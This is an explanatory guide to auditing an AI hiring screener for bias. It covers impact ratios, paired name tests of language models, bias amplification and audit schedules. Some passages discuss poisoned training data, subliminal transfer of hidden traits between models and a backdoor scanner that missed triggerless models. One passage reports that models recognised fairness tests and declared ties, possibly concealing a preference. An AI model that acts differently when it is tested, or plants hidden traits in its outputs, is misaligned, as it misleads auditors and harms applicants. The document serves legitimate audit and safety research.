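A defendant who would not reoffend has good reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge who wants to know what a score means needs the predictive value. Auditors can't determine from the data which measure matters more. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

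### Choosing a measure for the screener

Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment, and New York City's law already requires employers to publish impact ratios. In *What We Learned Auditing Sophisticated AI for Bias*, Hall (2022) recommends starting with simple measures with clear thresholds, because more complex ones are hard to explain and often have no agreed threshold. He also suggests turning the system's output into a yes-or-no outcome where possible, which the screener's recommendation already is.

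Error rates are riskier to use here. The company could count the screener as wrong whenever it disagrees with a recruiter's recorded decision. But if recruiters favour men over equally qualified women, a screener that copied them perfectly would have no errors in either group. The auditor could set a better standard by asking several experienced reviewers to reassess a random sample of résumés without names, although these reviewers may share the recruiters' biases.

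The auditor should calculate selection rates at the cut-off the company uses. For tools that produce scores, New York's law instead requires comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues criticise this as unrealistic because employers set their own thresholds. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, but 10% of the men and only 7% of the women reach the screener's cut-off of 70. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00 at the median but 0.70 at the cut-off applicants must meet.

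Audits also need to compare combinations of groups. Suppose a tool recommends 12% each of Black women and white men but 8% each of Black men and white women, with equal numbers in all four groups. The impact ratios by sex and by race are both 1.00, but the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest among the four groups is 0.67. Age is also worth including, even though New York's law doesn't require it. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

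An impact ratio doesn't take qualifications into account. If the women who apply are better qualified than the men, a ratio of 1.00 could hide unfair treatment. If they are less qualified, a ratio of 0.75 might have a legitimate explanation, so a low ratio is a reason to investigate further, not proof of unfair treatment.

The 0.80 threshold may soon lose some of its official backing. It comes from guidelines on employee selection that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US workplace discrimination law, plans to rescind. According to National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and the rule would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

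The US Justice Department argued in June that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of employment law, according to FindLaw. Former agency leaders reply that Supreme Court decisions over many years support enforcing the law as written, according to Husch Blackwell, a law firm. Even the EEOC has called the 0.80 threshold only a rule of thumb. The company can still use it as its own criterion, but the auditor shouldn't present it as a legal test of discrimination.

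### How precise an impact ratio is

An impact ratio calculated from decision logs is partly a matter of chance, especially when the tool selects few people. A common approximation for its 95% confidence interval is

ratio × e^(±1.96 × √((1 − p₁)/s₁ + (1 − p₂)/s₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates and s₁ and s₂ are the numbers of people selected. The table applies it to three cases with the same ratio. The last is one quarter of the screener's applications.

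| Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 4,000 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.83 |
| 400 of 5,000 | 500 of 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.71 to 0.91 |

With 100 applicants of each sex, the result is compatible with a tool that selects women 59% as often as men, and with one that slightly favours women. An auditor who reported only that the tool met the four-fifths rule would claim far more than the data support.

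Estimates for small groups can be imprecise even in large datasets. Suppose that in one quarter a hiring screener recommends 40 of 500 applicants from one ethnic group and 400 of 4,000 from the largest group. The ratio of the two recommendation rates is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 1.09. Even if the screener recommended 9% of both groups on average, the smaller group's ratio would fall below 0.80 about 8% of the time by chance. Including earlier quarters would add data but mix results from different retrained models.

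The company and the auditor agreed on a ratio of at least 0.80. They also need to decide whether the estimate or the lower end of its interval must reach that figure. Using the lower end is much stricter. Even if the screener recommended 10% of men and 9% of women, a ratio of 0.90, the auditor would need about 5,300 applicants of each sex before the whole interval was above 0.80. That is slightly more than apply in one quarter.

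Logs cover only the people who reached the screener. Hall gives the example of applicants with disabilities who can't use an online application system. They may never appear in the logs, so the impact ratio could look perfect even though the system excludes them.

### What 116 New York audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every bias audit published under New York City's Local Law 144 between July 2023, when the law took effect, and early November 2024. They knew of no public list kept by the city, so they spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages, auditors' websites and search engines. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers began saving permanent copies.

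Researchers found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether it covers their tools.

About 75% of the reports used records of real applicants and 16% used "test data", which the law allows when an employer has too few records. The researchers couldn't identify the source for the other 9%. Some test data had no clear connection to how the tool treats people. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

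The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data, and readers often can't tell how much of the data is the employer's. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington included identical results that probably came from the same analyses.

Pooling data across employers can hide a serious problem at one of them. Suppose one employer selects 50 of 500 men and 30 of 500 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.60. If the other employers select 950 of 9,500 men and 900 of 9,500 women, the pooled ratio is 0.93.

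In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. All of these ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition because the denominator should be the rate for the most selected group. Most of these audits came from one auditor, whose method of combining data sometimes put a different group in the denominator.

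The most common problem was missing demographic data. In 83% of the audits, the tool had evaluated some applicants whose sex or race was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to report the number of these applicants but excludes them from the impact ratios.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

To see how much the missing applicants could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all of them belonged to one group. If a tool selected s of a group's a known applicants, and x applicants are of unknown group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

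s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x)

In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be between 40/120 and 60/120, depending on how many of the 20 were selected. With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio would be between 0.67 and 1.00. Collecting more data doesn't narrow this range if the same share of applicants leave their sex unstated. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and 2,000 unknown, chance alone gives an interval of 0.78 to 0.83, but the missing data still leave a range of 0.67 to 1.00.

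If the applicants left out of the New York audits all belonged to one group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. When the researchers instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. They consider both assumptions unlikely. The percentages show how many published results depend on the applicants left out. They don't estimate how many tools actually fall below the threshold.

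The screener's auditor can do a little better by using the outcomes of applicants whose sex is unknown. Suppose that 4,000 men, 4,000 women and 2,000 people who did not state their sex apply in one quarter, and the screener recommends 400, 320 and 180 of them respectively. Without any assumption about the sex of the 2,000, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.40 to 1.74. If half of them are women, the ratio depends on how the 180 recommendations are divided between the women and the men.

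| Women among the 180 | Men among the 180 | Overall impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 0.84 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 120 | 0.73 |

The screener would pass in the first case and fail in the last. An auditor who calculated 0.80 from only the 8,000 known applicants would have no good basis for either verdict.

The obvious remedy is to ask applicants for demographic information and keep their answers from recruiters and the model. Hall argues that a company generally can't defend a failure to test for bias by citing privacy. Large US lenders have tested their models for years without direct access to demographic data, often by using Bayesian improved surname geocoding (BISG), which infers race from a person's surname and ZIP code. The company could infer sex from first names in a similar way.

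Random mistakes in these inferences make a gap look smaller because they mix the groups. Suppose the screener recommends 10% of men and 7.6% of women, a true ratio of 0.76. If the method misclassifies a random 10% of each sex, and the groups are the same size, the measured rates become about 9.8% and 7.8%. The ratio rises to 0.80, so the screener passes when it should fail. The auditor can estimate the error rate from applicants who did state their sex and correct for it, but the rate may differ for people who left the question blank.

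Errors in inferring race from names may not be random. If the screener marks applicants down because their names sound Black, the inference method will classify those same applicants as Black. It will misclassify Black applicants whose names don't affect their scores, so the measured gap between groups could be larger than the real one.

Inferred data are useful for deciding whether a gap deserves investigation and for narrowing the range of plausible results, but they are a poor basis for passing a screener whose ratio is close to 0.80. The problem could get worse if employers collect less information. Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* says the agency voted to propose ending the demographic reports that employers must file. New York's audits use the categories from those reports.

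### Paired tests of language models

Paired tests avoid the problem of missing demographic data because the tester assigns each résumé's identity. The method comes from labour economics, where researchers send employers matched applications. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) cites an experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

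Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this design to 14 language models. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real job advertisements, giving 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model received one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering that candidate a phone interview.

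The gap depends only on the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, only the white candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black candidate did in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an imbalance. If b and c are the two counts, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

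which here is about 186. If names made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation is a single model.

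A gap in percentage points can't be compared directly with the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5 Turbo output "yes" for 91% of candidates, so its gap of 2.12 points corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.98. At the screener's much lower selection rates, a gap of 2 points gives a ratio of 0.80.

An average gap near zero can also hide many changed decisions. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b gave different answers for 2,803 pairs of résumés, about 12% of the total, but the differences favored each group almost equally often. Either the names affected individual candidates in both directions, or the model's answers varied from run to run. To find out which, an auditor can submit some identical résumés twice and check whether the answers change about as often.

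### Why paired tests disagree

Other recent tests found smaller or different gaps. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates at a time, in hiring, lending and medical triage. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a clear difference between groups. However, names were the only sign of identity, and the study used only 12 basic applications in each field. The researchers warn that their results don't certify any deployed system as fair.

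How the researchers presented the candidates affected the rankings. When the models ranked four identical résumés with different names, they declared a tie every time. When asked what the request was for, they identified it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also declared ties when the résumés differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show whether the models had a racial preference or were hiding one. Candidates listed first gained about 0.11 of a place, an effect at least comparable in size to any effect of race or sex.

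The screener reads one résumé at a time, so the auditor should test it that way. The auditor should also check that every group has the same mix of applications. In one part of their study, Vohra and Ravikiran found that rewording the instructions appeared to lower the ratings of Black candidates by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the two groups had received different applications, and on the applications they shared, the effect was only 0.01 points.

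Which group a model appears to favour can depend on the output an auditor examines. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short assessment. All five gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. GPT-4o mini estimated $899 more for men, but in Gao and colleagues' test the same model had favoured women for interviews by 1.85 points.

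Part of that contrast may come from the wording of the résumés. Keita and colleagues changed descriptions as well as names and pronouns, so a man might be described as a "technical lead" and a woman as a "people manager", which a recruiter could reasonably see as a difference in experience. In a smaller experiment with 300 résumés, they tested the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The wording raised the men's salary estimates in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while the name, title and pronouns clearly did so in only four.

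The surrounding prompt can also affect gaps between groups. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic hiring details. The resulting gaps favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. Testing the screener's downloaded base model with a short prompt therefore can't substitute for testing the complete system with its real job descriptions.

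### What a name leaves out

A test that changes only the name can't detect a system's response to other signs of identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites studies in which language models made racist judgements from dialect alone, and in which the prose of résumés revealed demographic identity even after researchers removed identifying details. Changing only the name also can't show whether the screener penalises gaps in employment, which may affect many mothers, because both versions of the résumé contain the same gap. The auditor can test for this by adding or removing only the gap.

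For the main test, the auditor could take the latest quarter's 10,000 résumés and make two versions of each, one with a man's name and pronouns and the other with a woman's. A copy of the live system then scores each version separately. The auditor should also add a known penalty to some women's scores and check that the analysis detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran used this kind of check and measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, though their results were less reliable for the smallest differences.

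Suppose the screener recommends 9.3% of the male versions and 8.7% of the female ones. It recommends only the man in 180 pairs and only the woman in 120. McNemar's statistic is 11.6, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and this is evidence that the screener responds to signs of sex.

However, the names and pronouns explain only 0.6 percentage points of the 2-point gap between real men and women in the decision logs. Most of the gap probably comes from something else in the résumés. It could be a real difference in qualifications, or the screener could be penalising women for a feature that has little to do with the job.

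## Tracing bias back to its source

In the example, the decision logs show that the screener recommends men more often than women, by 2 percentage points, but they don't show that biased training data caused the gap. The mix of applicants may have changed, or the cut-off may turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in recommendations. Recruiters may widen the gap when they act on the scores, or someone may have poisoned the data. The auditor should check these explanations before blaming the recruiters' past decisions.

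### Ruling out other causes

Suppose the women's impact ratio was 0.90 in the September quarter and 0.80 in the December quarter. The auditor can find out whether the drop came from a change in the applicants or in the model by running both versions of the model on both quarters' résumés.

| | September applicants | December applicants |
|---|---|---|
| September model | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| December model | 0.88 | 0.80 |

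In this example, the new applicants lower the ratio by 0.08 whichever model scores them, and the retrained model lowers it by only 0.02. Most of the fall therefore comes from a change in who applied, perhaps because the company advertised different jobs. The screener may still treat the new applicants unfairly. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on 4 million real applications. The hiring algorithms in that study always give the same output for the same input, so the researchers could work out how applicants would have fared in jobs they never applied for. The screener's scores may vary between runs, so the auditor should score each résumé several times.

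Auditors can calculate the effect of the **cut-off** from the scores. Suppose men's scores average 54.6 and women's 53.1, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12. At its cut-off of 70, the screener recommends 10% of men and 8% of women, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.80. At a cut-off of 60 the ratio would be 0.87, and at 80 it would be 0.73. If someone raised the cut-off between two audits, the ratio could fall even though the model and the applicants stayed the same.

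Recruiters can create a gap between men and women after the model has produced its scores. The auditor can locate it by comparing men's and women's scores, recommendations and final approvals. To measure how much the scores influence recruiters, the company could hide them for a random 10% of applications. That would be 1,000 applications in one quarter, enough for a good estimate of how often recruiters follow the screener but only a rough estimate of the recruiters' own bias, because the measured gap would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

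Missing records can make it impossible to trace bias to its source. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency. Staff there choose search terms, a commercial platform returns matching candidates, and staff draw up a shortlist. Overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but for mid-salary jobs the women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 times the men's. The agency had no record of which candidates the platform left out or why staff chose the people they shortlisted. An auditor therefore can't work out afterwards how much of that gap came from the platform and how much from the staff.

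Deliberate poisoning may appear as a gap concentrated in a few accounts. Suppose a corrupt recruiter decides on 400 of the quarter's 10,000 applications, women submitted half of both groups, and he would normally approve 10%. Rejecting every woman would lower the women's overall approval rate by only 0.4 points, while approving every man would raise the men's rate by 3.6 points but make his record look very unusual. If all forty recruiters show a gap of about 2 points, a shared bias is therefore a more likely explanation than one corrupt recruiter. Even a concentrated gap doesn't prove intent, because a prejudiced recruiter and a bribed one could leave the same records.

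### Comparing the model's gap with the gap in its data

Once the auditor has ruled out these causes, the next step is to compare the model with the decisions it learned from. Bias amplification is the amount by which the model's gap exceeds the gap in the data:

bias amplification = (m̂ − ŵ) − (m − w)

Here m and w are the shares of men and women that recruiters approved, and m̂ and ŵ are the shares that the model recommends. Both pairs should come from the same applicants, ideally ones the model wasn't trained on. If recruiters approved 10.0% of men and 8.4% of women, and the model recommends 10.0% and 8.0%, then the data gap is 1.6 points, the model's gap is 2.0 points and the amplification is 0.4 points.

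Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, show which errors produce the amplification. Let FP be the share of a whole group that the model selects against the human decision, and FN the share that humans selected but the model doesn't. Then

bias amplification = (FP_men − FP_women) + (FN_women − FN_men)

Suppose the screener recommends 3.0% of men and 2.6% of women whom recruiters rejected, and rejects 3.0% of each group whom recruiters approved. The whole 0.4-point gap then comes from the extra men it recommends.

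Wang and colleagues measured amplification in models that mark school science answers. On five exam questions, the models widened the gap in top marks between pupils still learning English and other pupils by 0.7 to 1.6 points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap in the data. The researchers think this happened because training minimises the average error and high-scoring English learners wrote less than 1% of the answers, so the models learned what a good answer looks like mostly from other pupils' writing.

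For several groups and outcomes, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, use the average of

s × [P(model selects | group) − P(humans selected | group)]

where s is +1 if the group and the outcome occur together more often than chance in the data, and −1 otherwise. With two groups and one outcome, this gives half the figure from the first formula, so an auditor shouldn't compare results from the two. Positive and negative results can also cancel out in the average, so the auditor should report each group separately.

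Measured amplification also depends on the cut-off. Wang and Russakovsky re-examined an image model that labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true share was 71.2%. After they adjusted the cut-off so that the two shares matched, amplification, measured with an older formula, fell from 0.040 to 0.001. An auditor should likewise calculate the gap at a cut-off where the screener recommends the same overall share of applicants as the recruiters approved, and again at the real cut-off.

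*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) points out that zero bias amplification means only that the model reproduces the gap in its data. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in COMPAS, despite its large gap in false positive rates. They also found that amplification can vary considerably between training runs that produce equally accurate models, so one run is weak evidence. Tokas (2024) reports in *DPA* that some amplification formulas also have trouble with balanced data.

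*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) uses a simpler test on a model of medical language. It attributes a difference to the model rather than the data if the difference in the model's predictions runs in the opposite direction to the one in the data. Such a reversal is a useful warning sign, but the test misses a model that exaggerates a difference already in its data.

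### Retraining without the suspect records

Matching gaps are only a correlation, because the model could have acquired its gap elsewhere. Retraining gives more direct evidence. Suppose the auditor suspects that past rejections of applicants with employment gaps taught the screener to mark down mothers. The test has four steps:

1. Retrain several copies of the model without those rejections.
2. Retrain the same number of copies without an equal number of randomly chosen rejections.
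3. Score the same résumés with every copy.
4. Compare the average gap between men and women in the two sets of copies.

The random removals are a control, because removing any large set of rejections would probably raise everyone's scores. The auditor can also give the suspect records less weight in training, so that the model still learns about the jobs from them. If the gap shrinks only when the suspect records are removed, they helped cause it. If the gap stays the same, the cause may be elsewhere, or the remaining records may contain the same pattern.

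Because results vary between runs, the auditor needs enough copies. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d at the usual 5% significance level, the number in each set is roughly

16 × (SD/d)²

where SD is the standard deviation of the gap between runs. If the SD is 0.5 points, detecting a change of 0.5 points takes about 16 copies in each set. A change of 1 point takes only four by this formula, though it is less reliable for such small numbers.

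Wang and colleagues tried the reverse, adding 20 high-scoring answers by English learners to the training data. One version added new answers, and the other duplicated existing ones, which is a form of reweighting. The table shows the average bias amplification over ten runs, in percentage points.

| Exam question | No added answers | 20 new answers | 20 duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 |
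| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 |

The standard deviation between runs was 0.4 to 1.3 points, so none of the changes in the table is clearly larger than chance could produce. New answers seemed to help with the first three questions, which fits the explanation that the models had seen too few examples, but amplification rose slightly for the fourth. An auditor who ran each version only once could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

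### Finding the records that matter most

Retraining is slow if the auditor doesn't know which records to suspect. Data attribution, which traces a result to particular training records, can narrow the search. The auditor can adapt the influence scores used to look for poisoned records by replacing the single suspicious output with the gap itself:

influence of record z on the gap ≈ gradient(z) · [average gradient for men − average gradient for women]

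The averages cover the gradients that raise the scores of a fixed set of men's and women's résumés. A large positive value for a training record means that training on it widened the gap between men's and women's scores. One record's value is usually too small and uncertain to mean much, so the auditor should add up the values by recruiter, job type or résumé feature. If rejections of people with employment gaps account for much of the total, the auditor can test their effect by retraining the model.

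When another model wrote the training text, an auditor can also test for a particular bias. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, measure how much more likely each text becomes when the model first reads a statement of the suspected bias:

score = log P(text | prompt and statement) − log P(text | prompt)

One method compares a dataset's average score with the averages for 20 neutral statements of the same form, and flags the dataset if its average is more than three standard deviations above the mean of the neutral ones. The method flagged 15 of 24 datasets written by deliberately biased models and none of 12 neutral datasets. It caught all six datasets with a religious bias but only one of six with a gender bias. Because only 12 neutral datasets were tested, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 22%. The auditor also has to guess the bias in advance.

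In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) biased a model by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations. They found that the gradients of the text it then wrote correlated with that direction, which they consider promising for data audits.

### Bias that came with the base model

The screener may have inherited its gap from the weights of the downloaded base model. To check, the auditor can score the same résumés with the base model and the fine-tuned screener, then compare the gaps. Both models should get the same instructions and recommend the same overall share of applicants, or differences in either will also affect the comparison.

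In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, for example, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) asked a small language model to identify people's professions from their biographies and calculated a gap score from the differences in accuracy between men and women. The score was 10.3 for the base model and 13.2 after further training on 27,752 biographies written by people, so most of the measured gap was present before that training.

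An auditor can't reliably measure the data's contribution by subtracting one score from the other, because fine-tuning may replace a bias in the base model with a similar one from the new data. A better test is to fine-tune two base models on each of two datasets. For the screener, one dataset could contain the recruiters' decisions and the other decisions on the same résumés by reviewers who couldn't see names. The recruiters are the likelier source of the bias if the gap changes mainly with the decisions, and the downloaded weights are likelier if it changes mainly with the base model.

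*How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for Bengali. The choice of dataset sometimes changed which gender a model favoured, but the datasets alone couldn't explain all the biases.

### Bias from another model's outputs

Bias can also pass between models through training data. A company might use one model to write example résumés for training another, or a developer might train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) uses the term "bias inheritance" for social bias that a model picks up from text written by another model. Removing bias from the larger model doesn't guarantee that the smaller one will be unbiased. According to *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), distillation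 can make the smaller model rely more on misleading shortcuts, and the benefits of debiasing transfer best between models of similar size.

Reading the text may not reveal this bias, as the *Phantom Transfer* experiments showed for poisoned data. The same problem arises in "subliminal learning", where a model picks up a trait from another model's output on an unrelated subject. In the original 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers (described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026). They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same base model on the rest. The student often named the owl as its favourite animal, although the word never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

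Later researchers disagreed about when this happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model, and largely disappeared when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. They didn't find it in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports a meaningful effect in only one of four models, and none for a more complex idea such as "AI is superior to humans".

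Feng and colleagues showed that a teacher model's preference can pass to a student without LoRA. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest LoRA adapter chose the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Because the same data can be nearly harmless under one training set-up but not another, an auditor should test it with the company's own training settings.

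Two studies examined behaviour closer to group bias than a favourite animal is. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that learned from the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's. The researchers trained the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word or number, which carry more information than ordinary text.

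Cho and colleagues gave teacher models social stereotypes, then removed every reference to the target group from the stories the models wrote. Student models trained on these stories became more likely to give stereotyped answers when a question didn't contain enough information to answer it. Their scores on a bias measure rose by 16 to 25 points on average, depending on the model. These averages use the highest result from any stage of training, so they probably overstate the typical effect. Code transferred the bias less strongly, and mathematics had no meaningful effect.

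The increase was mostly confined to the targeted group. In one model, the score for bias against Muslims rose by 31.7 points, while the average for other religious groups fell by 3.0. A sudden change that affects one group but not similar ones is therefore a reason to look for poisoning, although ordinary prejudice can also single out one group.

These experiments show that a deliberately planted group bias can pass from teacher to student through text that looks harmless. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary biases spread this way by accident. When Cho and colleagues used a teacher without biased instructions, the students' bias scores barely changed. Data from a different family of models also had a weaker effect, and in one case reduced bias. An auditor who learns that the screener's developer used another model's text should test the screener for bias but shouldn't assume that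 the text passed any on.

### How a small gap grows over four retrainings

The screener also learns from decisions that its own scores have influenced. To see how a small gap could grow, suppose that:

- 5,000 men and 5,000 equally qualified women apply every quarter
- recruiters who ignore the scores approve 10% of men and 9% of women
- recruiters follow the screener's recommendation for 70% of applications, regardless of sex
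- each retraining uses only the latest quarter's decisions and adds 0.5 points to the gap it finds in them
- the screener always recommends 10% of men, and chance has no effect

The model at launch, trained on decisions made without scores, then has a gap of 1.5 points. The gap after each retraining is

new gap = 0.7 × old gap + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.5

The table also shows what would happen if recruiters always ignored the scores or always followed them.

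| Model | Gap if recruiters ignore scores | Gap if they follow 70% | Impact ratio at 70% | Gap if they follow all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| First retraining | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.82 | 2.0 |
| Second | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Third | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.77 | 3.0 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.76 | 3.5 |

A screener that passes the 0.80 criterion at launch fails it after the second retraining, although no recruiter has become more biased. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved that such growth has a limit if people keep making some decisions independently. If each round adds m independent decisions and k decisions copied from the model, and training adds at most δ to the gap, the total amplification can't exceed

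(m + k)/m × δ

The screener's gap would level off about 1.7 points (10,000/3,000 × 0.5) above the recruiters' own gap of 1 point. Keeping all earlier decisions in the training data would slow the growth, leaving a gap of 1.9 points after the fourth retraining, but would not change the limit.

A feedback loop doesn't always make bias worse. If retraining added nothing to the gap (δ = 0), it would stay at 1 point. Taori and Hashimoto illustrate this with images of women who could be either doctors or nurses. If two-thirds of the labels are "nurse", a model that always picks the more likely label will label every woman a nurse, and the next dataset will be more biased. A model that labels a random two-thirds of them as nurses will keep the proportion the same.

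Real loops may also be less regular than the example. Proskurina and colleagues trained their model for five rounds on biographies it had written itself. With one way of producing the biographies, the gap score rose from 13.2 to a peak of 20.4 in the fourth round, then ended at 19.4. With another, it reached 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. The model's ability to predict its own training text kept improving, so a company that watched only that measure would have had no warning.

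To spot the screener's drift, the auditor should score one fixed set of résumés, kept out of the training data, with every version of the model. This removes chance differences between applicants. The decision logs would be a poor way to spot the drift because, with 10,000 applicants, one quarter's gap has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, more than the whole rise over the year in the 70% case.

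The example also assumes that recruiters and applicants don't change. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) models a hiring committee that favours people like its own members, so each biased hire can strengthen the bias in later decisions. Rejected groups may also stop applying, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). If applications from women fell from 5,000 to 4,000 a quarter and the screener still recommended 8% of them, it would recommend 80 fewer women, but the impact ratio would stay at 0.80. The auditor should track the number of applicants from each group as well as the ratio.

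## Choosing the interval and the events that call for a new audit

In the feedback example, the screener meets the 0.80 criterion at launch but fails it six months later, after the second retraining. A company that audits once a year would not discover the failure until another six months and 20,000 applications had passed. Nobody has settled how often audits or monitoring should happen. According to Rao and colleagues, participants at NIST's workshops asked whether the timing should depend on the calendar, events or both, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked what should trigger a re-evaluation and when a company can stop re-evaluating a model.

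Most systems need a mix of three basic kinds of audit schedule. A company can audit on fixed dates, or after a re-audit event, which is a change or incident that calls for a new audit before the next scheduled one. It can also test live data continuously and call in an auditor when the results cross a limit.

### What waiting costs

Suppose that faults start at random times, that audits take place every T years, and that each audit independently has a probability d of finding a fault that is present. On average, a fault starts halfway between two audits, so the wait for the next audit is T/2. If that audit misses the fault, the company waits another T years for the next chance. The average number of misses before a success is (1 − d)/d, so

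mean delay = T/2 + T(1 − d)/d

The table multiplies this delay by the screener's 40,000 applications a year.

| Chance that one audit finds the fault | Applications exposed, yearly audits | Applications exposed, quarterly audits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 50% | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| 25% | 140,000 | 35,000 |

Quarterly audits that each find only 40% of faults have the same mean delay as perfect yearly ones. This favours frequent, modest checks over a rare, exhaustive one, but only if each audit has a new chance of finding what earlier ones missed. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of the 18 models whose planted behaviour had no trigger string, and running it four times a year would not have helped, so the auditor needs to vary the methods as well as repeat them.

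The formula also assumes that a fault lasts until an audit finds it. Some faults end sooner, for example when retraining happens to remove them, so the figures are too high for those.

### Auditing at each retraining

Faults that come from retraining start on the day the new model goes live. If the company audits every quarter, just before each retraining, a new fault affects almost 10,000 applications before anyone looks for it. With the same number of audits, the company could instead audit each new model before release, and a fault found then would affect no applications.

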